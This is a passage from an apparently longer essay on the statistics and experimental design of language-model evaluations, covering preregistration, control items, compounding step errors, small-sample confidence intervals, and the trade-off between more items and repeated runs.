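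The rule for the battery has the opposite weakness. If the true gap were exactly 25 points in every wording, each wording would have roughly an even chance of reaching the threshold, and the model would reach it in at least four of the five wordings only about 19% of the time. A real deficit of 15 points could matter a great deal in practice, but it would usually be labelled "undecided". I think this is acceptable for a claim as strong as "cannot undo", but an "undecided" result would not show that the model has no weakness.

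A 25-point drop also means different things at different accuracy levels. A drop from 95% to 70% multiplies the failure rate by six, while a drop from 60% to 35% less than doubles it. If the comparison level falls below 25%, no operation can meet the rule. A pilot can guard against this, provided the tester decides beforehand what to do with its results. For instance, if the nine operations average less than 60% on pilot items, the tester uses depth three in the main test and revises the claim to match.

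The 90% requirement is easier to defend. Formatting errors in one reply in ten should lower the scores for undo and the other operations by similar amounts, so they are unlikely to create a 25-point gap. The count of wordings is the weakest part, because five paraphrases by the same person can share an ambiguity, and their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than it appears.

### Why the plan has to come first

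Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate, under 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported a strong human-like effect, no effect, or the reverse effect. Some economists have argued that preregistration, committing to a plan before collecting data, is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro's reply, which is convincing for small test batteries, is that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary because a researcher can try many versions and report only one.

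Researchers can still make consequential decisions after registering a plan. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of omissions in medical advice, excluded empty replies and averaged scores by scenario. The researchers instead analysed individual replies and scored GPT-5.2's empty ones as omissions, and they disclosed the change. Under the registered analysis, five of six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not. In the invented battery, empty and truncated replies count as failures in the main score, and the log records how each one ended.

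Registration can be simple. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) saved its predictions and criteria in a file and recorded the file's timestamp and hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper acknowledges that this is a local record, not an independent registry. A public registry is better evidence because a tester who controls the files can also control the dates. The plan should also list any earlier trial runs, including prompts the tester tried and dropped.

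If the tester finds a mistake later, the original text should stay in place with a dated amendment below it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) did this when its authors realised they had departed from their registered margin. The departure had changed the main result, so they went back to the original margin.

The plan for the battery covers only swap, undo and restore. If rename scores 30 points below the other operations, that result is a new lead and needs its own claim and another set of fresh items.

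## Controls that show the test itself works

A rapid Covid test has a control line that should appear whether or not the person is infected. If the line is missing, the test has failed and a negative result can't be trusted. The invented battery has no such control yet. To pass the undo item, the model has to read the starting values, understand "undo" as the answer key does, work out the final state and write it in a form that the script accepts. A pass shows that all four steps worked, unless the model took a shortcut. If the model fails, at least one step went wrong, but the tester can't tell whether it was working out the state, which is the only step the tester's claim is about.

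A positive control removes the difficulty under test and keeps the other stages of the task. A negative control checks for shortcuts by using a condition in which a high score would show that the test rewards something other than tracking state.

### Items the model should pass

The planned replication needs undo items like this one. Red, blue and green start at 4, 9 and 2. The instructions are to set blue to 3, set blue to 8, undo the last change, and set green to 5. The right answer is red 4, blue 3, green 5.

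| Control | Example | A failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Operation applied once | Blue is 9. Set blue to 3. Set blue to 8. Undo the last change. (Blue 3) | The meaning of "undo", or a weakness that appears even in short items |
| Reading back an untouched value | Same four instructions. What is in red? (4) | Reading the prompt, or the reply format |
| Restating the operation | How many earlier changes do two undo commands in a row cancel? (Two) | An ambiguous instruction |
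| Correct answer fed to the scorer | "Red: 4, Blue: 3, Green: 5" | The scoring script |
| Reference program | A program carries out the instructions and gets 4, 3, 5 | The answer key, or an item with no valid answer |
| Full answer within the limit | Copy this line: red 4, blue 3, green 5 | The output limit or the format |

Two instructions could test a single undo, but the answer would be 9, the starting value, so a model that ignored both instructions would pass. If the model passes the short item but fails at depth four, it interprets "undo" correctly here and fails for another reason. If it fails the short item too, it may be misinterpreting the word or may be unable to undo anything.

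Asking the model to restate the operation helps separate these, though a model can explain a rule correctly and still not follow it. The tester can also rescore the saved replies with a second answer key, based on the other reading of "undo". If the failed replies match that key, the model correctly carried out an instruction the tester didn't mean to give.

The scorer needs its own check because models often ignore the required format. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count repeated letters and reply with a bare number. Of 45,287 replies, 8.6% contained something else or nothing. Their script took the last whole number in the reply, so "Let me count them one by one" followed by 55 was scored as 55. A stricter script would have rejected that reply, and scripts can also reject correct answers that are phrased differently. The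 tester should feed the scorer wrong answers as well as correct ones, since a script that accepts everything would pass a check that used only correct answers.

Some failures happen before the request reaches the model. For two of the models Dai and Fan tried, the provider returned an error whenever the prompt included an instruction to reply with only a number, but the error carried the status code for success. A script that checked only the status code would have recorded an empty reply, and the tester would have scored it as a failure to count. Both models answered counting questions normally without that instruction.

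The output limit is harder to check with an easy item. When Dai and Fan allowed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 128 tokens, its counting appeared to break down somewhere between 39 and 65 items. With 8,192 tokens, it reached 320 to 424. Under the lower limit, the model had begun to count in prose and run out of tokens, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it scored 0 out of 60. It started counting in prose only at the length where it appeared to break down, so a control with ten letters would probably have passed. An easy control shows that a correct answer fits within the limit, but not that the model will keep its reply short on harder items. The log of how each reply ended shows whether the model ran out of tokens on those items.

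Writing a reference program also forces the tester to settle cases that the instructions leave open. For example, if an item deletes blue and then copies blue into red, red could either become empty or keep its value. The tester has to choose one to write the program, and can then state the rule in the prompt.

### Scores that a shortcut could earn

Before testing any model, the tester can try the battery on a few programs that don't track state. One returns the starting state, and another gives each cell the last value mentioned next to its name. On the undo item above, the first outputs 4, 9, 2 and the second outputs 4, 8, 5, so both fail, as they should.

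The two programs do better on some other items. The first gets a restore item right if the checkpoint comes before the first change, because restoring it brings back the starting state. The second solves every item that consists only of setting and overwriting. The comparison level includes both operations, so if the model passes those items by looking up the last value next to each name, part of the gap between them and undo items reflects the difference between looking up a value and tracking state. The tester can fix this by adding a copy operation, as in "overwrite red with 6, copy red into blue, overwrite red with 1." Blue should now be 6, which the model can't find by looking up the last value written next to blue's name.

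Some published test items can also be answered correctly without carrying out the procedure. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) prints a five-step arithmetic procedure with the inputs x = 8 and y = 7 and the correct answer 8. The additions and subtractions of y cancel out, so the procedure returns x whatever the inputs are. The open model gpt-oss-120b replied 8 without showing any steps. It may have carried out the procedure internally, but a program that always returned the first input would have scored the same.

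A model can also pass without tracking anything if it favors one number. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, asked models to think of four numbers and, without revealing them, duplicate the list and then move and remove entries. If the steps are followed correctly, the last remaining number always matches one set aside earlier, so any matching pair counted as correct. DeepSeek-R1 gave a matching pair in 59 of 150 trials, against about 10% for random guessing. In 48 of the 59, the number was 7. A program that always answered "7 and 7" would score 100%, so DeepSeek-R1's 39% is very weak evidence of tracking. A benchmark that states the starting values can avoid this problem by spreading the correct answers evenly over the possible numbers.

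Shuffling the operations tests whether order matters. If the instructions in the undo item become "set green to 5, set blue to 8, set blue to 3, undo the last change", blue ends at 8 instead of 3. The tester scores the new replies against both the old answer key and the new one. A model that follows the order should pass on the new key and fail on the old one. A model that does well on the old key is probably ignoring the order. The running totals that Hou and colleagues used can't pass this control, because reordering the operations doesn't change the total.

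### What depth alone does to a score

Suppose a model carries out each operation correctly with probability q, its errors are independent, and any error spoils the final answer. It then gets an item of depth K right with probability q<sup>K</sup>.

| Success per step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 98% | 92% | 82% | 36% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 0.5% |

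If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, its accuracy falls from 82% at ten steps to 36% at fifty, even if it has no special weakness on long items. For the same reason, a tester can't compare undo items of depth eight with overwrite items of depth four.

The invented battery keeps the depth at four throughout, which removes most of this problem. A little remains because a swap changes two cells and an overwrite changes one. If the model makes its errors per changed cell, an item with one swap and three overwrites has five chances for error. At 90% accuracy per change, the model would get 59% of such items right, against 66% of items with four overwrites. That seven-point gap could appear without any weakness at swapping, but it is well below the 25-point threshold.

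To compare a real curve with q<sup>K</sup>, the tester estimates q, the single-step success rate, from short items, predicts the score on longer ones and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. A small error in q can cause a large error in the prediction. If a model gets 98 of 100 single-step items right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.4%. Over ten steps, that range gives predicted scores of 48% to 95%, so a score of 60% would be consistent with independent errors. With 980 of 1,000 right, the predicted range narrows to between 73% and 88%, and 60 correct answers in 100 would be too few for independent errors to explain.

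The shape of the curve provides a test that doesn't require knowing q. If errors are independent, accuracy falls to 20% at about 7.2 times the depth where it falls to 80% (log 0.2 / log 0.8 ≈ 7.2). A much smaller ratio means that something changes as the items get longer.

Several things break the assumption of independence, and they affect accuracy differently. An error in blue does no harm if a later instruction overwrites blue, and a model that writes out its steps may notice a mistake and correct it. Both make accuracy fall more slowly. Guessing does too, because a model that guesses between two possible answers will still be right about half the time. Accuracy falls faster if the model finds later steps harder because there is more text to search or the numbers have grown. If a misunderstanding affects every step, all the errors in an item can occur together, and depth may hardly matter.

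### Five to 95 steps of arithmetic

Panda and colleagues built 55 datasets to measure how well models follow a written procedure. Each item gives two numbers and a list of steps, such as adding the second input to the previous result, and asks for the final value. Each dataset has 1,000 items, with 100 at each length from 5 to 95 steps in intervals of ten. The datasets vary the inputs, the arithmetic operations, and the look-back, which is how many steps back an instruction can refer to for a value. Look-back 1 allows only the previous result, while look-back 7 allows any of the last seven.

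The latest version covers 15 models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. Their average accuracy falls from 63% at five steps to 20% at 95. An earlier version covered 14 models, which averaged 61% at five steps. If a single model scored 63% at five steps and its errors were independent, it would get each step right about 91% of the time and solve about 0.02% of items at 95 steps, roughly a thousandth of the observed 20%.

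The average combines models with overall scores from 1.5% to 60%, so these figures don't show that models become more careful in long procedures. Two imaginary models are enough to reproduce them. If one gets 99% of steps right and the other 80%, their average score is 64% at five steps and 19% at 95. That average doesn't follow q<sup>K</sup>, even though each model does exactly. The comparison therefore has to use one model and one type of item at a time.

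The effect of look-back is a better candidate for a special difficulty, since accuracy fell by 18 points between look-back 1 and look-back 7 over the same range of lengths. But the study used single-operation items only at look-back 1. At higher settings, every item mixed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and mixed items scored 22 points lower on average than single-operation items. If both figures pool all the datasets, they could largely reflect the same difference. Comparing only mixed items at look-back 1 and look-back 7 would separate the effect of look-back from the effect of mixing operations.

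The controls in this study are uneven. Panda and colleagues computed every answer with a reference program, allowed 32,768 tokens of output, and reran replies that reached the limit without a correct answer. But they included no items with fewer than five steps, so the 63% doesn't show how much of the initial shortfall comes from difficulty following steps. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 2% overall, yet the paper prints a reply in which it works through a five-step item perfectly. One-step items would have shown whether this model can't follow procedures or has some trouble with the test.

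The prompt may have caused some of the failures, because it required every intermediate step but also required the output to contain only the tagged answer. Mistral-7B answered 12 on the item whose answer is 8, then worked through the steps correctly to 8, and then repeated 12. The scoring rule took the first answer, so this counted as a failure even though the model had tracked the values correctly. Across models, the share of replies with an answer the script could read fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures. Missing answers could therefore account for at most 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy, and probably fewer, because some of those replies would have been wrong anyway.

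Feeding correct answers to the scorer would have been useful here as well. The median answer to a multiplication-only item is about 6 × 10<sup>31</sup>, and the script compares answers to three decimal places. For inputs with decimal fractions, a standard program keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds after every multiplication, so its last digits can be wrong. The scorer could then reject an answer more accurate than the answer key. The published program also skips any line that causes an error, such as a division by zero, and continues. Unless the item generator excludes such cases, an item with no valid answer could still get an answer key.

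### Counting identical letters

The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* tested 126 model variants by asking them to count repeated symbols until they failed, and called the result Stable Counting Capacity. Each stage used 16 random lengths within 20% of a target, and a model moved on to longer sequences if its average error was below 5% of the target. A model that always gave the same number would fail, since its average error would be about 10%. The threshold is still lenient for exact counting, because a model that was off by nine on every sequence of around 200 symbols would pass.

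The later version covers 205 models and requires the exact number. It tests every length from one item upwards and sets the boundary at the length where exact answers stop being the majority. The median boundary is 50 items and the highest is 627. The first question has only one item, so it serves as the simplest positive control.

Independent errors can't explain how counting fails. Over five repeated scans of Claude Fable 5, accuracy stayed at 80% or above up to 313 letters and fell to 20% by 345. If errors were independent, accuracy would follow q<sup>K</sup>, and a model with 80% accuracy at 313 letters would have 78% at 345. Most of the other models in this comparison dropped just as steeply. Unlike the averages for arithmetic procedures, these curves are for single models, so combining strong and weak models can't have distorted them.

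Dai and Fan tested several other explanations for the sudden drop. They asked two models to copy the sequence without counting it. Claude Sonnet 5 copied correctly up to 448 items but counted only to 89, so its counting failed at a much shorter length than its copying. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 and counted to 352. These limits are close enough that trouble copying the sequence could partly explain its counting failure.

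The controls also included long tasks for three models in which every step has its own text, such as a chain of words that each point to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of about 300 links and applied 320 additions and subtractions to a running total without its accuracy collapsing. This shows that it can carry out long procedures when it can refer to each step by its text. When the letters are identical, a note such as "40 so far" doesn't show which letter was the fortieth.

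The answer format made no consistent difference, and a calculation ruled out guessing. A model that could narrow the count only to four possible values would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false stable range of 49 lengths.

The choice of symbols affected how far a model could count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted to 370 when the letters were separated by commas, but only to 42 when they were separated by section signs. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, however, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in capacity, while the way of writing explained 6%. These results support the ranking of the models much better than they support any single capacity figure.

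| Control | Panda and colleagues | Dai and Fan, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest item | 5 steps | 1 letter |
| Reading back the input | None | Copying, in two models |
| Correct answer | Computed by a program | Known from the length of the sequence |
| Output limit | 32,768 tokens, with reruns | 8,192 tokens, with 16 configurations rerun at four times the limit |
| Guessing | No separate check | Calculated bounds |
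| Other ways of presenting the items | None | 11, in 16 models |

The counting study is the better controlled of the two, but its most informative controls cover two or three of 205 models. For the other models, the sudden drop is well established, but its cause is less so.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Tower of Hanoi results that Lawsen disputed come from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and checked each move with a simulator. Accuracy also collapsed on River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers interpreted these results as evidence of a limit on the models' ability to reason.

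Lawsen was right that the larger River Crossing instances are unsolvable, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under these rules. A reference program would have caught the problem. With six pairs, the twelve people and the boat can be arranged on two banks in only 8,192 ways, and a computer can search all of them in well under a second.

Panda and colleagues cite a later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in which models did much better on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi. With only solvable puzzles, they could handle more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model only has to discover one short pattern. A solvable puzzle of this size needs a boat for at least four, so two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, without any actor leaving their agent. A hundred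 pairs take 197 crossings this way. The result does show that models can sometimes solve puzzles that need many moves.

The replication still found failures on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where output limits are a poor explanation. The unsolvable instances account for much of the River Crossing result, but the early Hanoi failures remain unexplained.

Shojaee and colleagues included one good control. They gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and the models still failed. This suggests that finding a method wasn't the main obstacle, but it doesn't separate mistakes in carrying out the moves from reluctance to write them all down. A copying control, in which each model is given a complete, correct list of moves and asked to copy it exactly under the same limit, would have helped. If a model copied all 1,023 moves for ten disks, neither the limit nor the length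 of the answer could explain its failure to solve the puzzle. If it stopped halfway, its puzzle score would be weak evidence about its reasoning.

The collapse could also come from ordinary errors adding up. Every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a graph against the number of disks makes a steady error rate look like a cliff. This is what would happen to a model that gets 99.9% of moves right:

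| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Shojaee and colleagues found that models used fewer reasoning tokens on the hardest puzzles, although they had plenty left, and a constant error rate gives no reason to expect that. The researchers could have tested the explanation directly with single-move items, by showing a model positions from the middle of a solution and asking for the next move. If a model got 99.9% of those right but solved none of the ten-disk puzzles, accumulated independent errors would be a poor explanation, because a model with that error rate should solve about a third of them.

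## What one run, three runs and more can show

Suppose the invented battery has passed its controls and the model has no special weakness, succeeding 80% of the time on each of the twelve operations. One run will still contain 2.4 failures on average, and the probability of three or more is 0.44. The three failures in the first run are therefore about what a tester should expect from a model that is no worse at undoing than at overwriting.

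Testing three items per operation and suspecting any operation the model fails at least twice often flags an operation that is no weaker than the others. If the model has an 80% success rate on every operation, an operation scores 0/3 with probability 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.008 and 1/3 with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.096, for a total of 0.104. The probability that none of the twelve operations scores this low is (1 − 0.104)<sup>12</sup> = 0.27, so at least one looks weak 73% of the time although none is.

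| Fresh items per operation | Chance that at least one of the twelve gets half or fewer right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 0.3% |

The 73% chance is high mostly because the tester looks at twelve operations and picks the worst. If the tester names undo in advance, the chance that it scores 0/3 or 1/3 by bad luck is 10%. The replication plan therefore lists the three suspect operations before new data is collected.

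### What a perfect score leaves open

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are plausible given a result. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval splits the remaining 5% evenly between its two ends, so it excludes a rate if a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time at that rate. If the model passes three items out of three, the lower end is the rate p at which it would pass all three 2.5% of the time, so p<sup>3</sup> = 0.025 and p = 0.29. The upper end is 1, because a perfect model would also get 3/3.

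| Result | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1/1 | 0.03 to 1 |
| 3/3 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 0/3 | 0 to 0.71 |
| 10/10 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 30/30 | 0.88 to 1 |

The nine operations that passed the first run each scored 1/1, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 3%. The failures are just as uninformative. Even if undo failed on all three fresh items, its true success rate could be as high as 71%. That is 19 points below the comparison level of 90%, and the claim in the plan requires a gap of 25.

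Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed score and n the number of items. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on this theorem. But after three passes out of three, p is 1, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

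In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. The normal approximation's 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time even at 100 items, and much less often for small sets. With three items and a true rate of 80%, the most common result is 3/3, and the interval contains the true rate only 48% of the time. With 30 items and a true rate of 90%, it does so about 81% of the time.

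Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They prefer either the Wilson interval, which is a corrected form of the bell-curve formula, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely.

| Result | Lower end, normal approximation | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 100% | 29% | 44% | 40% |
| 10/10 | 100% | 69% | 72% | 72% |
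| 30/30 | 100% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues favors the Bayesian interval because it draws the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, as that interval assumes (an appendix tries other distributions). The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, so it is the safer choice for three or ten items. With thirty items, the choice among the last three hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items, so their disagreement with Miller is smaller than it looks.

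### Telling 90% from 60%

Suppose the model's true success rate is 90% on overwrite items and 60% on undo items. With three items of each kind, undo will score at least as well as overwrite about a third of the time. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level requires about 30 independent items per operation.

The typical result would then be 27/30 against 18/30, with exact intervals of 73% to 98% and 41% to 77%. If both operations had the same success rate, a difference this large would appear less than 2% of the time, so the slight overlap between the intervals is not a reason to attribute it to chance. For the rates to be equal, both estimates would have to be off in opposite directions, which is less likely than either being off alone.

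The planned comparison is slightly easier because the comparison level averages nine operations. With 30 items per operation in each wording, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the undo score, and the gap has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 9 points, which is still large for a rule with a threshold of 25. If the true gap is 30 points, the measured gap reaches 25 in a given wording about 71% of the time, but in at least four of the five wordings only about 54% of the time, assuming chance errors are independent across wordings. With 100 items per operation, the chance of reaching 25 in at least four wordings rises to 82%. With only 30, a real weakness of this size will come out as "undecided" fairly often.

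### When one or three samples are enough

If the model restores the right values in all three cells in a single sample, and the answer was too hard to guess, then it can produce that answer under those conditions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the extreme case of a model that solves an important open problem. Nobody would object to a sample of one there, because the chance of solving it by luck is close to zero. Very few benchmark items are like this, and Wang points out that a test made of them would usually produce no successes and therefore no information.

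A model that passes a task once may not pass it every time. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs. The 24 is the right number for a claim that the model can sometimes do a task, but somebody who wants to rely on the model should care more about the 12.

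A single failure shows that the model doesn't always succeed, which is rarely news.

Three samples are enough when the explanations being compared make very different predictions. A model that gets a copying control right 95% of the time has a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing three in a row, so if that happens, the tester should look for a broken script before running anything else. Three fresh items can also refute the claim that a model always fails, because a single success is enough. But three items can't distinguish a 90% success rate from a 60% one, and most claims about a weak operation require that kind of distinction.

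Three complete runs of a large set are much more informative than three samples. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs. The overall score was fairly steady because of the number of answers in each run. For 33 of the 43 requirements, GPT-5 produced the same number of valid test cases every time. These results are good evidence that rerunning the same requirements makes little difference to the overall score, but they don't show how GPT-5 would do on other requirements.

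### More samples or more items

A tester with a budget of 60 samples for undo can write 60 items and run each once, or write 20 and run each three times. The two designs provide different amounts of information.

Each item has its own success rate. Some undo items are easy and the model nearly always gets them right, while others nearly always defeat it. The variation in these rates is the between-item variance. Given an item, the model may still pass on one sample and fail on the next, and the average of this variation is the within-item variance. For I items with R samples each, the score as an estimate of performance on all possible items has

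error variance = between-item variance / I + within-item variance / (I × R)

and the standard error is its square root. R appears only in the second term. More samples per item average out the luck of each reply, but they can't correct for having happened to write 20 hard items.

If the average success rate is 0.7, the total variance of a pass-or-fail result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If 70% of that variance is between items, the between-item variance is 0.147 and the variance between runs of the same item is 0.063. For 20 items run three times each, the error variance of the average score is 0.147/20 + 0.063/60 = 0.0084, and the standard error is 0.092.

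| Design | Samples | Standard error for new items | Standard error for these items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, once each | 20 | 0.102 | 0.056 |
| 20 items, three times each | 60 | 0.092 | 0.032 |
| 20 items, unlimited repeats | – | 0.086 | 0 |
| 60 items, once each | 60 | 0.059 | 0.032 |

Running the same 20 items three times instead of once reduces the error by a tenth. Adding five new items and running all 25 once would reduce it by the same amount. Using the 40 extra samples on new items would reduce it by more than 40%.

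The last column concerns only how the model would score on average if it answered the same items repeatedly. Repeats improve that estimate a lot. The undo claim needs a different estimate because it covers every item the generator could produce, not just the 20 it did produce.

Treating the 60 results from 20 items as independent is a common mistake, and it would give a standard error of 0.059 instead of 0.092. Five wordings of one item are also a cluster of related results and can't count as five items. Miller calculated the standard error both ways for MGSM, a mathematics test that translates each question into several languages. Treating the translations as separate questions gave 0.86 points, and allowing for the clusters gave 1.62.

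### How much of the variance lies between items

The 70% figure in the example is an assumption, but a realistic one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems with two prompts, for 15,840 scored runs in total. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the between-item share of the total variance. With the more detailed prompt, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744 after they excluded two models with inconsistent settings.

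The correlation is high because most problems were either easy for a given model or far too hard for it. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Because so few problems had mixed results, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

Miller had worked through a more favourable case, in which item success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so only a third of the variance lies between items. Running every item twice cuts the error variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five ninths. The reduction approaches two thirds as more runs are added. Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest that this example overstates how much repeats reduce the variance, at least for programming problems.

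A leaderboard can easily imply differences between models that the data don't support. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting scores on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set of 99. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

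Their study used one benchmark and mostly one temperature, 0.3, which is fairly low. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A higher temperature usually makes replies more variable, which raises the within-item share and makes repeats more useful. A battery with many items of medium difficulty would have the same effect.

Wang found that the noise from sampling replies is usually larger than the noise from choosing questions when comparing two models on the same questions. This does not contradict the points above, because a question that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the gap between them. Most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in individual replies, which averages out over repeats.

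Averaging over many samples can make much smaller differences between models detectable. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for significance if a tester ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many samples lowers it to between 2 and 4.

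Temperature also changes the balance between reply noise and question noise. On CRUXEval, which asks models to predict what short programs do, most of the noise was reply noise at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Whether to repeat the same items depends on the comparison. The undo and overwrite scores in the invented battery come from different items, so differences in item difficulty don't cancel, and the tester should add new items instead of repeating old ones. The tester could also match each undo item with an overwrite item that has the same starting values and the same other operations. The difficulty of large numbers or awkward cell names would then mostly cancel. When the same items are tested under two answer protocols, the comparison is already paired, and repeats are much more useful.

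### When repeats are still needed

Running 60 items once gives a good estimate of the success rate and a valid interval for it, but doesn't show how much the score would change if the model answered the same items again. Suppose 42 of the 60 pass. The model might always pass those 42 and always fail the other 18, or it might have a 70% chance of passing each item. A single run can't distinguish these cases. Anand (2026) says in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that you can't compute a single-run design's noise floor, the smallest difference it could distinguish from chance, from that design alone.

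Few papers provide the information needed to judge this. Anand audited 628 papers and found that only 16.7% by human coding, or 20.0% by automated coding, stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

A small pilot can separate the two kinds of variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs. They found that this was enough to estimate the intraclass correlation to within about 0.1 on average when they checked the estimate against the other half of the problems. For the battery, the tester could run 30 undo items three times each, calculate the correlation, and decide how to use the rest of the budget.

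Repeats also make sense when items are expensive. An expert may need hours to write and check one professional task, while another sample costs a few cents. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of samples per item:

R* = √(within-item variance × cost of an item / (between-item variance × cost of a sample))

On their benchmark, R* rises above 1 once a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 samples. But the number of runs must be whole, and when the same model compares only whole numbers, the threshold for a second run rises to about seven samples. A program can generate undo items with almost no effort, so beyond the pilot the battery should use each item once.

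Any claim about a particular item needs repeated runs of that item, and a comparison of wordings needs repeated runs of each wording. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that with one sample per prompt, a tester can't tell the effect of the wording from random variation between replies.

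### Why failures improve on the second run

The model that succeeds 80% of the time on every operation failed swap, undo and restore in the first run and passed the other nine. In the second run, the tester should expect it to score 80% on both groups. Its score would rise from 0% to 80% on the three it had failed and fall from 100% to 80% on the rest, even though the model hasn't changed.

Results selected because they were extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again, because part of what made them extreme was luck. This is called regression to the mean. A tester who reruns only the failures will see improvement and may credit a new prompt for it. Rerunning the passes as well guards against this mistake, because the drop in their results shows the same effect of luck.

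The effect is weaker when items really differ in difficulty. With the earlier average of 0.7 and intraclass correlation of 0.7, an item that failed once has a 21% chance of passing when rerun, and an item that passed has a 91% chance. The difference between the two groups shrinks from 100 points to 70, and it always shrinks to the intraclass correlation. It usually shrinks further on fresh items of the same type, because a fresh set doesn't repeat the unusually hard items.

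Sediqin and colleagues observed this pattern in AI agents. They first recorded one run per task for each of five models, then repeated 50 tasks five times under the same settings. The benchmark classes each result as a pass, a partial success or a fail. The share of tasks that changed class during the five repeats ranged from 18% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Among these unstable tasks, those first recorded as passes averaged 0.12 to 0.31 points lower in the repeats, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those first recorded as fails averaged 0.27 to 0.67 points higher.

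The direction of these changes is weaker evidence than it seems. If a task recorded as a pass is unstable, at least one repeat must have scored lower, so the average was bound to tend downwards. For fails, it was bound to tend upwards, as Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge. A more useful result is that the average change across all tasks was at most 0.03 for every model. Individual tasks moved both ways while the overall score barely changed, so a stable total on the invented battery wouldn't show that the same operations had failed in each run.

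Newer models and a different benchmark gave similar results. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a computer's command line, 68 of 180 recorded passes changed to fails at least once in five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, the count was 21 of 43.

Five repeats don't measure instability very precisely either. In an earlier round, Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 25.3% of 87 tasks. The later round used 50 of those tasks, so about 13 should have been unstable, but 23 were. That difference is hard to attribute to chance alone. The provider's service may have changed between rounds, although the settings hadn't. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures.

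### Repeats at temperature zero

Repeated runs on a hosted model can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes its most probable token. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly affects the calculated probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can reverse their order, and everything after that point may differ.

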